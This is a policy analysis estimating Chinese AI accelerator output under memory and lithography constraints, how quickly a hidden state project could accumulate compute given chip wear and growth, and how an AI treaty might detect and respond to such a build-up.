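The last column shows each count multiplied by the chip's rated speed, about 0.5 H100e for the 950 and 0.8 for the 910C. The 910C is older but has a higher rated speed because its two logic dies are much larger.

Without foreign memory, China could keep making only the 950PR and the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, which together total 500,000 H100e. The smuggling figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls them speculative.

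Other forecasts for 2026 were lower. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. IFP's totals for American designers imply that a B300 equals about 3.8 H100e, which puts IFP's range for Huawei at 240,000 to 610,000 H100e. Another forecaster expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a quarter of that, or about 300,000 H100e, coming from Ascends made in China. Most of the rest would have been imported Nvidia H200s.

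The 950PR seems to explain most of the difference. Without it, Epoch AI's total falls to 500,000 H100e, well inside IFP's range. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR early this year, and the lower forecasts were made when HBM seemed to limit nearly everything Huawei could build.

Each of these figures covers only part of the country's output. DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors together to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026. If Huawei makes 1.5 million of them and the other vendors' chips average half an H100e each, made-in-China output in 2026 is about 1.2 million H100e.

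### Plenty of logic, little memory

Estimates of Chinese output can differ twentyfold depending on whether the analyst counts logic dies or memory. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. With enough memory for every logic die SMIC could make, Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100e. But SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or 200,000 to 240,000 H100e.

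HBM is scarce partly because it is hard to assemble. The manufacturer thins the memory dies, makes vertical connections through them, and bonds eight or more into a stack. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so if each of eight layers goes on correctly 95 percent of the time, only 66 percent of the stacks work.

Epoch AI's memory model turns wafers into accelerators like this:

accelerators = HBM wafers × Huawei's share × usable gigabytes per wafer ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

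The number of wafers comes from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. The rate would then nearly double each year to reach 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that in 2026 Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM made by XMC, a memory maker that produces a tenth as much as CXMT.

Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches a rate of 30,000 only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. At the full December rate, Huawei would get 306,000 HBM wafers in a year. A quarter of that is about 76,500, which Epoch AI estimates would be enough for 240,000 accelerators with 96 gigabytes each, or about 3.1 per wafer.

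Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree closely on Chinese HBM in 2026, but the agreement is weak evidence because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer figures. Recent news suggests that both may have been too optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If that memory comes from abroad, Chinese HBM is further behind than the model assumes, and a one-year delay would push every later figure back a year.

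Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about 37,000 dollars), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about 20,000 dollars. Cambricon, a Beijing rival, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent over the same period.

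### Using ordinary memory instead

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power phone memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

The 950PR and 950DT perform the same number of operations per second, but the 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. A model has to read its stored parameters for each word or part of a word it writes. A chip holding 100 gigabytes of parameters could read them all at most 16 times a second with the 950PR's memory and 40 times with the 950DT's. The 950PR would write at less than half the speed of the 950DT whenever memory speed was the limit.

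Slow memory matters less when a chip reads a long prompt, because the chip handles many words for each pass through the parameters. Huawei sells the 950PR for this job. Pre-training also processes long passages at once, so slow memory should hurt it less than it hurts a chatbot. It would be a bigger problem for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. SemiAnalysis considers LPDDR unsuitable for leading models that rely on reinforcement learning.

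A covert project might accept slower chips, using them for pre-training and saving its HBM for other work. Going by this year's mix, ordinary memory would give it about three times as much computing power as Chinese HBM alone, though each H100e would be less useful.

### The ceiling through 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Other Chinese designers would get the remaining 35 percent of CXMT's HBM. If they use as much logic per unit of HBM as Huawei does, the national total would be about 1.5 million H100e a year.

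In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030. The scenario assumes 2 million memory wafers a month and a future chip, the Ascend 980, that is eight times as fast as the Ascend 950 and has 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei has published no specifications for the 980.

The figure of 2 million wafers is well above other forecasts. The table scales Epoch AI's result down in proportion, with 30 percent of the wafers going to HBM in each row.

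| Memory wafers a month in 2030 | Source of the wafer figure | Huawei's output in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 490,000 | SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast for CXMT alone | 3–4.4 million |
| 1.4 million | An estimate for all Chinese makers, cited by Epoch AI | 8–13 million |
| 2 million | Epoch AI's optimistic assumption | 12–18 million |

At the top of that range, logic would probably run short as well. The chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, a 70 percent yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip implies a 12 percent yield on an 800-square-millimetre die. The same defect rate gives 35 percent at 400 square millimetres, the size of the Ascend 950's logic dies. A wafer fits about 143 of those, so about 50 would work. With two dies in each accelerator and a packaging yield of 80 percent, one wafer supplies 20 accelerators, or 10 H100e.

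At that rate, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take 100,000 to 150,000 wafers a month, more than the 80,000 that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have in 2027. Huawei is building its own factories, which could add a lot of capacity, but nearly all of it would still use foreign lithography machines.

### From one lithography machine to finished accelerators

If every tool has to be Chinese, the calculation starts with immersion machines. An exposure here means one wafer passing once through a machine.

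accelerators = machines × exposures per hour × uptime × 8,760 hours ÷ exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator × packaging yield

Nobody outside the programme knows how fast or reliable the Chinese machines are, so the first three inputs below are largely assumptions. The others come from published figures for the Ascend 950 and for early yields.

| Input | Value | Basis | Result for one machine in a year |
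|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour | 100 | Assumed; ASML's best machine manages 330 | |
| Uptime | 60% | Assumed | 526,000 exposures |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 30 | 19 multipatterning masks, plus 11 assumed | 17,500 wafers |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | Dies of 400 square millimetres | 2.5 million dies |
| Die yield | 15% | Middle of the 10–20% that a former SK hynix executive expects | 376,000 working dies |
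| Dies per accelerator | 2 | Ascend 950 | 188,000 pairs |
| Packaging yield | 80% | Epoch AI's figure for the 910C | 150,000 accelerators |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.5 | Ascend 950 | 75,000 H100e |

The figure of 19 masks is the one James cites for 7-nanometre chips made without EUV.

Five such machines, the number Aishengna delivered this year, would make enough logic for 375,000 H100e a year even if 85 percent of the dies were faulty. This estimate is consistent with SemiAnalysis's finding that Huawei needs only part of SMIC's capacity. But Aishengna's machines are still on trial at 28 nanometres and can't yet print 7-nanometre layers.

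The calculation uses the Ascend 950 throughout, although China will have faster chips in the 2030s. Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's gains through 2028 to come from putting more silicon in each package, since SMIC's next process is only about 20 percent denser. A chip that is faster because it contains more silicon also uses more of each wafer, so H100e per wafer would rise much more slowly than the speed of each chip.

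### Sharing the machines with memory

An all-domestic accelerator also needs memory printed on Chinese machines, and CXMT is already one of Aishengna's reported customers. Suppose a memory wafer needs 15 immersion exposures, half as many as a logic wafer. This is another assumption. Epoch AI's figures imply 3.1 accelerators for each HBM wafer, compared with 8.6 for each logic wafer in the table above. The machine time for one accelerator is then:

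logic: 30 exposures ÷ 8.6 accelerators = 3.5 exposures

memory: 15 exposures ÷ 3.1 accelerators = 4.8 exposures

Memory would take 58 percent of the machine's time, so one machine could supply about 63,000 complete accelerators a year, or 32,000 H100e. That is less than half the figure for logic alone. Five machines would supply 160,000 H100e a year, and supplying a million H100e a year would take about 31 machines.

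Ordinary memory would put the result somewhere between 32,000 and 75,000 H100e per machine, because a factory doesn't lose any of it in stacking.

A government could also buy foreign HBM before a treaty took effect and use all of its Chinese machines for logic. In 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled enough foreign HBM for 1.6 million 910Cs. The five machines in the example would need about two years to make the logic for that many accelerators. These accelerators would not count as all-domestic, but a hidden project would not need domestic HBM during those two years. Inspectors would therefore want to know how much HBM a country held when the treaty began, as well as how much it was making.

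### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the yearly output of one machine that makes both logic and memory changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. The starting figure is 32,000 H100e.

| Input | Poor value | Output in H100e | Good value | Output in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour | 50 | 16,000 | 200 | 64,000 |
| Accelerators per HBM wafer | 1 | 14,000 | 9 | 51,000 |
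| Uptime | 30% | 16,000 | 90% | 48,000 |
| Logic die yield | 5% | 17,000 | 35% | 42,000 |
| Immersion exposures per logic wafer | 40 | 28,000 | 25 | 34,000 |

Machine time matters most, because doubling the number of machines, their speed or their uptime doubles the output of both logic and memory. Better logic yield helps less because the same machines still have to make the memory. Raising logic yield from 5 to 35 percent gives seven times as many working logic dies per wafer but only about 2.5 times as many finished accelerators.

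The inputs could also all be poor or all good together. A young industry with slow machines would probably have poor yields too, since engineers learn to fix both by running wafers. With every poor value in the table, one machine makes about 2,300 H100e a year, and with every good value it makes about 270,000. The range is this wide mostly because no one has published data on how the Chinese machines perform. A reliable report of their speed and uptime in a working factory would narrow it more than any new forecast of SMIC's yields.

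This assumes that lithography is the slowest step, but other tools could hold production back. Less demanding layers need older lithography machines, and every layer needs resist and equipment for coating, developing, etching, deposition and inspection. HBM also needs machines to etch and fill the vertical connections, thin the wafers and bond the dies.

China has had less reason to replace some of these because it can still import them. Epoch AI lists bonding, dicing and alignment machines as free of export controls, and SemiAnalysis says that CXMT can buy leading equipment for making vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. Chinese versions are starting to appear, including a machine for hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper without solder, that the toolmaker Naura unveiled in March 2026. The flash-memory maker YMTC is moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese tools,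 according to TrendForce. It bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022, so a large memory maker can change suppliers within a few years if it has to.

### Three output cases

The three cases below combine the calculation with the dates and numbers of machines suggested by ASML's history. Each output figure is for the first full year of production, before any growth, and counts accelerators whose logic, HBM and packaging are all Chinese.

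| Case | First full year | Machines making AI chips | H100e per machine | All-domestic output a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2036 | 5 | 2,300 | About 10,000 H100e |
| Central | 2032 | 10 | 16,000 | About 150,000 H100e |
| High | 2030 | 30 | 32,000 | About 1 million H100e |

In the low case, Chinese machines reach 7 nanometres in 2036, the later of the two dates the AI Futures Project gets by comparing Yuliangsheng's prototype with ASML's old machines. This case uses the poor value in the table above for every input. Five machines is a small number for 2036, but chipmakers with working ASML machines might be slow to give production time to worse Chinese ones.

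The central case starts in 2032, two years after a state that disregarded cost could plausibly have made its first working chips. By then China would have built about 140 immersion machines if it made five more each year than the year before, though many of the early ones might never be good enough for 7-nanometre chips, and most of the others would go to ordinary chips. The case assumes that ten make accelerators, each producing half the 32,000 H100e calculated above, to allow for shortages of resist, stacking equipment or other tools. The one-half is a guess, and a severe shortage of any single tool would cut output much further.

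The high case needs almost everything to go well. Aishengna would have to meet its 2027 target and keep expanding quickly, and the 44 machines it built in 2030 would have to be good enough for 7 nanometres. The government would also have to assign 30 of them to accelerators, and no other tool could be in short supply. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines will succeed before 2030. Even in the high case, a million H100e would be a third or less of what Huawei might make that year with foreign machines, so it stays below the ceiling.

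## Years needed to build up a large stock, counting wear and growth

In its first full year, an all-domestic industry might make from about 10,000 H100e in the low case to a million in the high case. A hidden project would probably receive only part of that, and some of its chips would break while it waited for more. But output would grow after the first year, and over a decade that growth can matter more than the first year's output.

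The time to reach a given stock has two parts:

years from now = years until all-domestic production starts + years of accumulation

The wait from December 2026 is about three years in the high case, five in the central case and nine in the low case. A project that needed 10 million H100e would spend longer accumulating chips than waiting for the first ones.

### The stock formula

Let P be the number of H100e a year that the project receives when production starts. P equals the industry's first-year output multiplied by the diverted share, the fraction that goes to the project. If the industry makes 150,000 H100e that year and the project gets 10 percent, P is 15,000.

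Output then grows at a rate g, so t years after the start the project is receiving P × e^(gt) a year, where e is about 2.718. Chips also fail. If a constant fraction d of the working chips fails each year, a chip made at time t has a chance of e^(−d(T − t)) of still working at a later time T. Multiplying these two expressions and adding up every moment from the start to time T gives the working stock:

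S(T) = ∫ P e^(gt) × e^(−d(T − t)) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

S(T) = P(e^(gT) − e^(−dT)) / (g + d)

The term e^(gT) is the factor by which output has grown since the start, and e^(−dT) is the fraction of the earliest chips that still work. Dividing by g + d converts yearly output into a stock. After enough years, e^(−dT) is nearly zero, and the stock is about the current yearly output divided by g + d. With g at 0.3 and d at 0.1, a project would own about two and a half years' worth of its current supply.

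Both rates are continuous, so they differ from ordinary yearly percentages. Growth of 50 percent a year means g = ln 1.5, or 0.405. With a wear rate of d = 0.2, a batch loses about 18 percent of its chips in a year, and the average chip lasts 1/d, or five years.

If output doesn't grow, the formula reduces to:

S(T) = P(1 − e^(−dT)) / d

The stock can never pass P/d, where P is yearly production and d is the fraction of the stock lost each year. If P is 100,000 H100e a year and d is 0.2, the limit is 500,000 H100e, because a stock of that size loses 100,000 a year, as many as the factories deliver. The project would reach 100,000 H100e after 1.1 years and 432,000 after ten years, but it would never reach a million.

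Growth in output removes the limit. If output in the same example grew 50 percent a year, the project would have a million working H100e after 4.6 years. Output would then be 6.46 times its starting level, and 40 percent of the first chips would still work, so the formula gives 100,000 × (6.46 − 0.40) / 0.605, or about a million. By then the factories would have delivered 1.35 million H100e, of which 350,000 would have failed.

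The formula treats first-year output as the rate at the moment production starts, which slightly understates growing output. It also assumes that chips fail at the same rate throughout their lives, but new hardware often has more faults than hardware that engineers have run for a while. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on a recently introduced accelerator, found frequent failures in large jobs. A young Chinese industry would be shipping similarly new hardware for years.

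### How long chips last

Published claims about the life of AI chips range from one year to more than eight. The shortest comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported that a data-centre GPU would last one to two years at normal utilisation, and three at most. Its source was an investor's post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer, whose identity Tom's Hardware could not verify. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), repeats the estimate and attributes the short life to heat and electrical stress. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the quote to what was probably a paid interview, where experts have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

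Goedecke also collected evidence that chips can last much longer. In the coolest section of the cabinets in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, over 95 percent of the GPUs still worked after three years. After six years, over 90 percent of the GPUs nearest the cold air in that section still worked, as did over 60 percent of those farthest from it, which is a loss of roughly 2 to 8 percent a year. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Neither company gave a failure rate, and Goedecke notes that Amazon may have been replacing broken chips from a reserve.

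Newer chips run hotter than Titan's and may fail more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100. But most failure figures from modern clusters count job interruptions, and a chip that interrupts a job usually hasn't failed permanently.

Meta's training of its Llama 3 models shows the difference between the failure rate and the wear rate. *AIReSim* (2026) reports 466 failures in 54 days, and *LUMION* (2025) attributes about half of the interruptions on the cluster of 16,000 GPUs to GPU hardware. That is about 1,600 GPU hardware failures a year, or one for every ten GPUs. This is probably the origin of the 9 percent annual failure rate that the news site SpaceDaily attributes to a Meta study. The failure rate would equal the wear rate only if Meta had discarded every faulty GPU.

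Many GPU failures don't require replacing the GPU. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 Nvidia GPUs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois for 855 days. The least reliable component was a small processor that manages the GPU. Its errors nearly always crashed the user's job, but rebooting the server cleared them. One recovery took 23 hours. The engineers replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory. On average, each server was available 99.5 percent of the time.

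*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. Over 11 months, one cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days and the other 2.3. Each server holds eight GPUs, so if every failure had destroyed one GPU, the clusters would have lost about 30 and 11 percent of their GPUs a year. The actual losses must have been much lower, because network links, file systems and a driver bug caused many of the failures. Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in the cluster with more failures, which also trained language models. Kokolis and colleagues think heavier workloads may explain the gap, and a hidden project would also run its chips hard.

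*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports the highest figure, hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's clusters. Many of those failures needed a repair by the vendor. If IBM had scrapped the failed hardware, it would have lost between a fifth and nearly half of its stock each year. The wear rate therefore depends partly on whether a project can get its hardware repaired. A Chinese project using Chinese accelerators presumably could, since the manufacturer would be in the same country and under the same government.

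The calculations below use wear rates of 10 and 30 percent a year (d = 0.1 and d = 0.3), which correspond to average lives of ten years and about three. The Titan data and the age of chips still in service suggest that 10 percent is more accurate for well-cooled Nvidia hardware. The 30 percent rate reflects the pessimistic claims and the possibility that early Chinese chips are fragile or that a hidden site has poor cooling.

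### Breaking down and falling behind

Much of the public argument about chip lifetimes is about depreciation, which spreads the cost of a chip over the years in which a company expects it to earn revenue. Amazon lengthened that period for its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three years is realistic for AI chips, while Nvidia defends four to six. Burry estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by 176 billion dollars between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

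A chip can lose its commercial value while it still works. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more by giving its electricity to newer chips that do more work per watt. At some point an old chip costs more to power and cool than its output is worth. Leading developers also stop training frontier models on older chips. Epoch AI found that, among five chip designs released since Nvidia's V100, the median time from release to last use in a frontier training run was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. For earlier designs, the median was 2.6 years.

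None of this belongs in d. A four-year-old accelerator still performs as many operations a second as when it was new, and treaty limits are set in operations. A state project has no shareholders and would retire working chips only if it ran short of power or space. Its newer chips would also improve less on its old ones, because Chinese foundries are increasing transistor density slowly. If a treaty stopped other countries from building better accelerators, the hidden chips would fall behind only the project's own later ones.

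### What is known about Ascend chips

Nobody has published multi-year survival data for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, and no all-domestic accelerator exists to test. Available reports describe unstable systems, which is not quite the same as chips wearing out.

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran two large models on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Under sustained load, faults in the chips' processing cores intermittently crashed the program, and Yu had to restart it. According to one error message, the chip had tried to use a memory address outside the valid range, which points to software more than to damaged silicon. Yu made the service usable with an automatic restart, a lighter load and twelve patches to Huawei's version of the software that serves the models. The multimodal model then scored at least as well as a reference version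 on standard tests. This test of one server running finished models is weak evidence of how Ascends would hold up in a long training run across thousands of servers. DeepSeek's failure to finish a training run on Ascends is a worse sign, although no outsider knows whether chips, links or software caused it.

TweakTown's *Huawei's new Ascend 910C AI GPUs have major issues* reported that the 910C had overheating problems, that some of the chips had stopped working, and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had put off large-scale adoption. The article is a weak source and gives no failure rate, but the Titan record makes heat a plausible cause of early failures.

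Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, often with optical links. Epoch AI points out that a larger connected system needs more switches, ports and optical modules, and fails more often than a rack of 72 chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 200,000 Ascend 950s. If they failed as often as the GPUs in Meta's less reliable cluster, a training run using all of them would be interrupted about every nine minutes. American companies already train on very large clusters, so engineers can deal with interruptions, but they lose training time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* puts the training time lost to saving progress at 12 to 43 percent. Cui and colleagues calculate that operators need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover GPU failures.

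Spare capacity and lost time affect how much useful work a stock of chips can do, but not its size. A project that wanted 100,000 H100e working at all times might have to collect 120,000, which would take at most a fifth longer if supply was steady or growing and few chips failed.

### Years to reach each size

The table applies the formula to the three output cases, using a guessed output growth rate of 30 percent a year in each. The total number of lithography machines China has built grows about 20 percent a year between 2032 and 2040 on the middle path, and about 36 percent a year between 2030 and 2035 on the fast path. Better yields and less downtime would make chip output grow faster than the number of machines, and shortages of resist or memory equipment would slow it.

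Each range gives the result at 10 percent wear, then at 30 percent. The times run from the start of all-domestic production, so they don't include the wait before it begins.

| Case and start | Diverted share | 1,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e | 10 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, 2030 | 100% | 9 hours | 5 weeks | 11–12 months | 5.5–6.7 years |
| High, 2030 | 10% | 4 days | 11–12 months | 5.5–6.7 years | 13.7–15.4 years |
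| Central, 2032 | 100% | 2 days | 8 months | 4.3–5.2 years | 12.2–13.8 years |
| Central, 2032 | 10% | 3–4 weeks | 4.3–5.2 years | 12.2–13.8 years | 21–23 years |
| Low, 2036 | 100% | 5 weeks | 5.5–6.7 years | 13.7–15.4 years | 22–24 years |
| Low, 2036 | 10% | 11–12 months | 13.7–15.4 years | 22–24 years | 31–33 years |

In the central case, a project that took every all-domestic accelerator would have 100,000 H100e in the second half of 2032 and a million in 2036 or early 2037. A project that took a tenth of them would reach 100,000 in 2036 or 2037 and a million in the mid-2040s. Taking all of them for years would leave none for other Chinese customers, which might be practical if those customers could still buy chips made on imported machines.

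The longest times in the table are extrapolations more than forecasts, because 30 percent growth can't continue for decades. To reach a stock of 10 million H100e starting from a tenth of the central output, the industry would have to make about 36 million H100e a year by the early 2050s. At the central case's 16,000 H100e per machine, that would take about 2,300 lithography machines making only AI chips. The shorter times are more plausible. In the high case with full diversion, reaching 10 million within six years would take about 130 machines making AI chips, and China would have built about 610 machines by 2035 on the fast path.

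### What moves the result most

The time needed to reach 1,000 H100e depends almost entirely on the start date. Even a tenth of the low-case output would supply that many within a year, so the difference between the high and low cases is mostly the six years between their start dates, 2030 and 2036. The start date is also the main factor for 100,000 H100e if the project gets all the output in the central or high case.

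For a million H100e or more, the amount that the project receives in the first year matters most. After the early years, when e^(−dT) has become negligible, the formula gives a simple rule for how long a smaller supply delays a project:

extra years = ln(number of times smaller) / g

At 30 percent growth, a tenfold cut in P adds 8.8 years, whether the cut comes from a smaller industry or a smaller diverted share. First-year output is a hundred times larger in the high case than in the low case, so under full diversion, building up a million H100e takes 11 months in the high case and nearly 14 years in the low case.

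Wear matters much less than public debate about chip lifetimes might suggest. Raising the wear rate from 10 to 30 percent a year divides the long-run stock by (0.262 + 0.3) / (0.262 + 0.1), or about 1.55. Growing output makes up for that in at most 1.7 years, so chips that last three years instead of ten would be a minor setback for a project with an expanding factory.

If output does not grow, wear can be decisive. The next table shows how many years the central case needs to reach a million H100e under full diversion at different rates of output growth.

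| Growth in output each year | Years at 10% wear | Years at 30% wear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | Never |
| 15% | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 2.8 |

With no growth and 30 percent wear, the stock levels off at 500,000 H100e. Even 15 percent growth removes that limit, and once growth passes 30 percent, faster growth adds little. A treaty that kept the hidden industry from expanding would accomplish more than one that slowed an expansion already under way.

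The government could also increase supply faster by reassigning lithography machines than by waiting for growth. The central case gives AI chips only ten of about 140 machines. If 50 of the 140 could print 7-nanometre layers, no other tool ran short and the government gave all 50 to accelerators, first-year output would be 750,000 H100e. A project that took all the output would have a million H100e in about 1.2 years instead of more than four. Reassigning machines could save more time than any plausible improvement in how long chips last.

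Wear does the most damage to a project that already has chips but no factory yet. If the project starts with a hidden stock S₀, the formula needs an extra term, S₀e^(−dT). Suppose China kept 100,000 H100e of imported accelerators hidden when a treaty began in 2028. By the start of all-domestic production, which is 2032 in the central case, 67,000 H100e would still work at 10 percent wear a year, but only 30,000 at 30 percent. New chips would then quickly outnumber the old ones if the project took most of the output. If it got a tenth, which is 15,000 H100e in the first year, the old stock would still be larger for at least a year.

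### When the frontier keeps growing

So far the targets have been fixed, as they would be under a treaty that capped everyone's computing power, but other countries might keep building. In Epoch AI's data, the largest single data centre passed 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and a million in mid-2026. In the high case with full diversion, China would reach 100,000 in early 2030, five years behind, and a million at the end of that year, four years behind. In the central case, it would be about eight years behind at 100,000 and ten at a million.

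Let F be the size of the largest data centre when all-domestic production starts, and f its growth rate. Dividing the stock by the frontier gives the project's relative size:

S(T) / (F e^(fT)) = (P / F) × (e^((g − f)T) − e^(−(d + f)T)) / (g + d)

If output grows faster than the frontier (g > f), this ratio eventually passes one, though it may take a long time. If the two grow at the same rate, the ratio levels off at P / (F(g + d)), and the stock catches up only if that number is larger than one. At 30 percent growth and 10 percent wear, the project's first-year supply would have to exceed 36 percent of the frontier. If the frontier grows faster than output, the ratio rises for a while because the project starts with nothing, then peaks and falls, so a project that hasn't caught up by the peak never will.

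The largest sites have been doubling every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's simulations that allow for errors in its data mostly gave between 2.3 and 5.1 times. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's whole stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the frontier keeps growing at that rate, and the project's output grows 30 percent a year with 10 percent annual wear, the ratio of its stock to the frontier would peak after about 11 months, at a third of P / F. The project could therefore catch up only if its first-year supply were three times as large as the biggest data centre in the world. If the frontier grew 2.3 times a year, the supply would have to be twice as large.

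No case comes near that. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. If the frontier then grew 3.3 times a year, it would reach about 40 million H100e two years later, when production starts in the high case. A project that took all 1 million H100e made in the first year would peak at under 1 percent of the frontier.

A site of 40 million H100e would draw about 34 gigawatts at the current efficiency of Colossus 2. That is hard to imagine by 2030, and growth will probably slow before then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, and much of the remaining growth in computing power has come from more efficient chips. The next table therefore starts from 3.7 million H100e in 2028 and shows slower growth after that. It assumes full diversion,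 output growing 30 percent a year and 10 percent wear.

| Growth of the largest site after 2028 | High case catches up after | Central case catches up after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 years | 8.5 years |
| 10% a year | 4.3 years | 15 years |
| 20% a year | 8.8 years | Over 30 years |
| 30% a year | Never; levels off at 44% | Never; levels off at 4% |
| 3.3 times a year | Never; peaks below 1% | Never; peaks near 0.01% |

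In the central case, even 10 percent growth elsewhere nearly doubles the time China needs to catch up. If other countries build at close to today's pace, a stock of chips made only with Chinese tools stays a small fraction of the frontier, as those who call Chinese output marginal expect.

The comparison changes again if treaty members stop making accelerators but keep running the ones they have. The MIRI draft allows replacements, but under a treaty that closed the factories, the declared clusters would wear out. Suppose the largest site shrank from 3.7 million H100e in 2028 at the same wear rate as the hidden stock. In the central case with full diversion, the hidden project would catch up 5.4 years after production started at 10 percent wear, and after 2.9 years at 30 percent. Faster wear would help the hidden project because it could replace its broken accelerators and the other countries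 could not.

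## Whether a treaty could detect and answer the build-up in time

A hidden project with its own chip factory would keep growing until somebody stopped it. Treaty members would not have to catch it at the first chip, but they would have to stop it before its stock became dangerous. The outcome depends on whether they respond faster than the chips accumulate. Their response time is the sum of four delays:

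response time = noticing + confirming + agreeing + acting

Noticing the project takes until someone outside it has a reason to suspect it. Confirming the suspicion means collecting evidence that other governments will accept. The treaty's members then have to agree on what has happened and what to do about it. Acting takes until the project stops receiving chips or can no longer use the ones it has.

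Any of the four can be the slowest. An Iranian opposition group revealed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and UN inspectors visited it in early 2003. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006, so most of the delay came after the plant was public knowledge.

### The comparison with nuclear breakout

Nuclear negotiators measure a similar race by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb:

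breakout time = enriched uranium needed for one bomb ÷ amount enriched per month

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and it aims to notice within a month if that much goes missing. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. This lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, giving other governments longer to respond.

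Scher and colleagues follow similar reasoning in their timetable for registering existing AI chips. Authorities would have one day to register clusters of 10,000 H100e, ten days for clusters of 1,000 and 100 days for clusters of 100. Each deadline is about how long a cluster of that size would need to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's absolute limit.

Chips are only partly comparable to uranium. Weapons designers know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how many chips it would take to build a dangerous AI, and the number falls as algorithms improve. A cluster can train one model after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. The owner can also copy a finished model, so destroying the cluster would not eliminate the model.

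A breakout estimate also starts from centrifuges that inspectors have already counted. An undeclared chip factory is more like a secret enrichment plant, and the IAEA has relied on member states' intelligence agencies to find those. Scher and colleagues note that satellite images and documents from member states helped it investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. Intelligence also prompted it to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. Inspectors can swab for the traces of uranium that enrichment leaves, but chips leave nothing comparable.

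Scher and colleagues define breakout in AI as the time between starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. They acknowledge that it may be short if countries keep their AI chips, but say it might be "a decade or more" if members dismantled the chips and the supply chain. A country with a hidden factory and its own toolmakers would already have done much of the work that would otherwise take that decade.

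Nuclear weapons programs may also be getting harder to detect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog simulated a contest between technologies that help countries build weapons and technologies that help others detect them. They concluded that detection alone might no longer be enough unless governments also controlled the technologies that help builders. For AI chips, the equivalent technologies would be lithography machines and other chipmaking tools.

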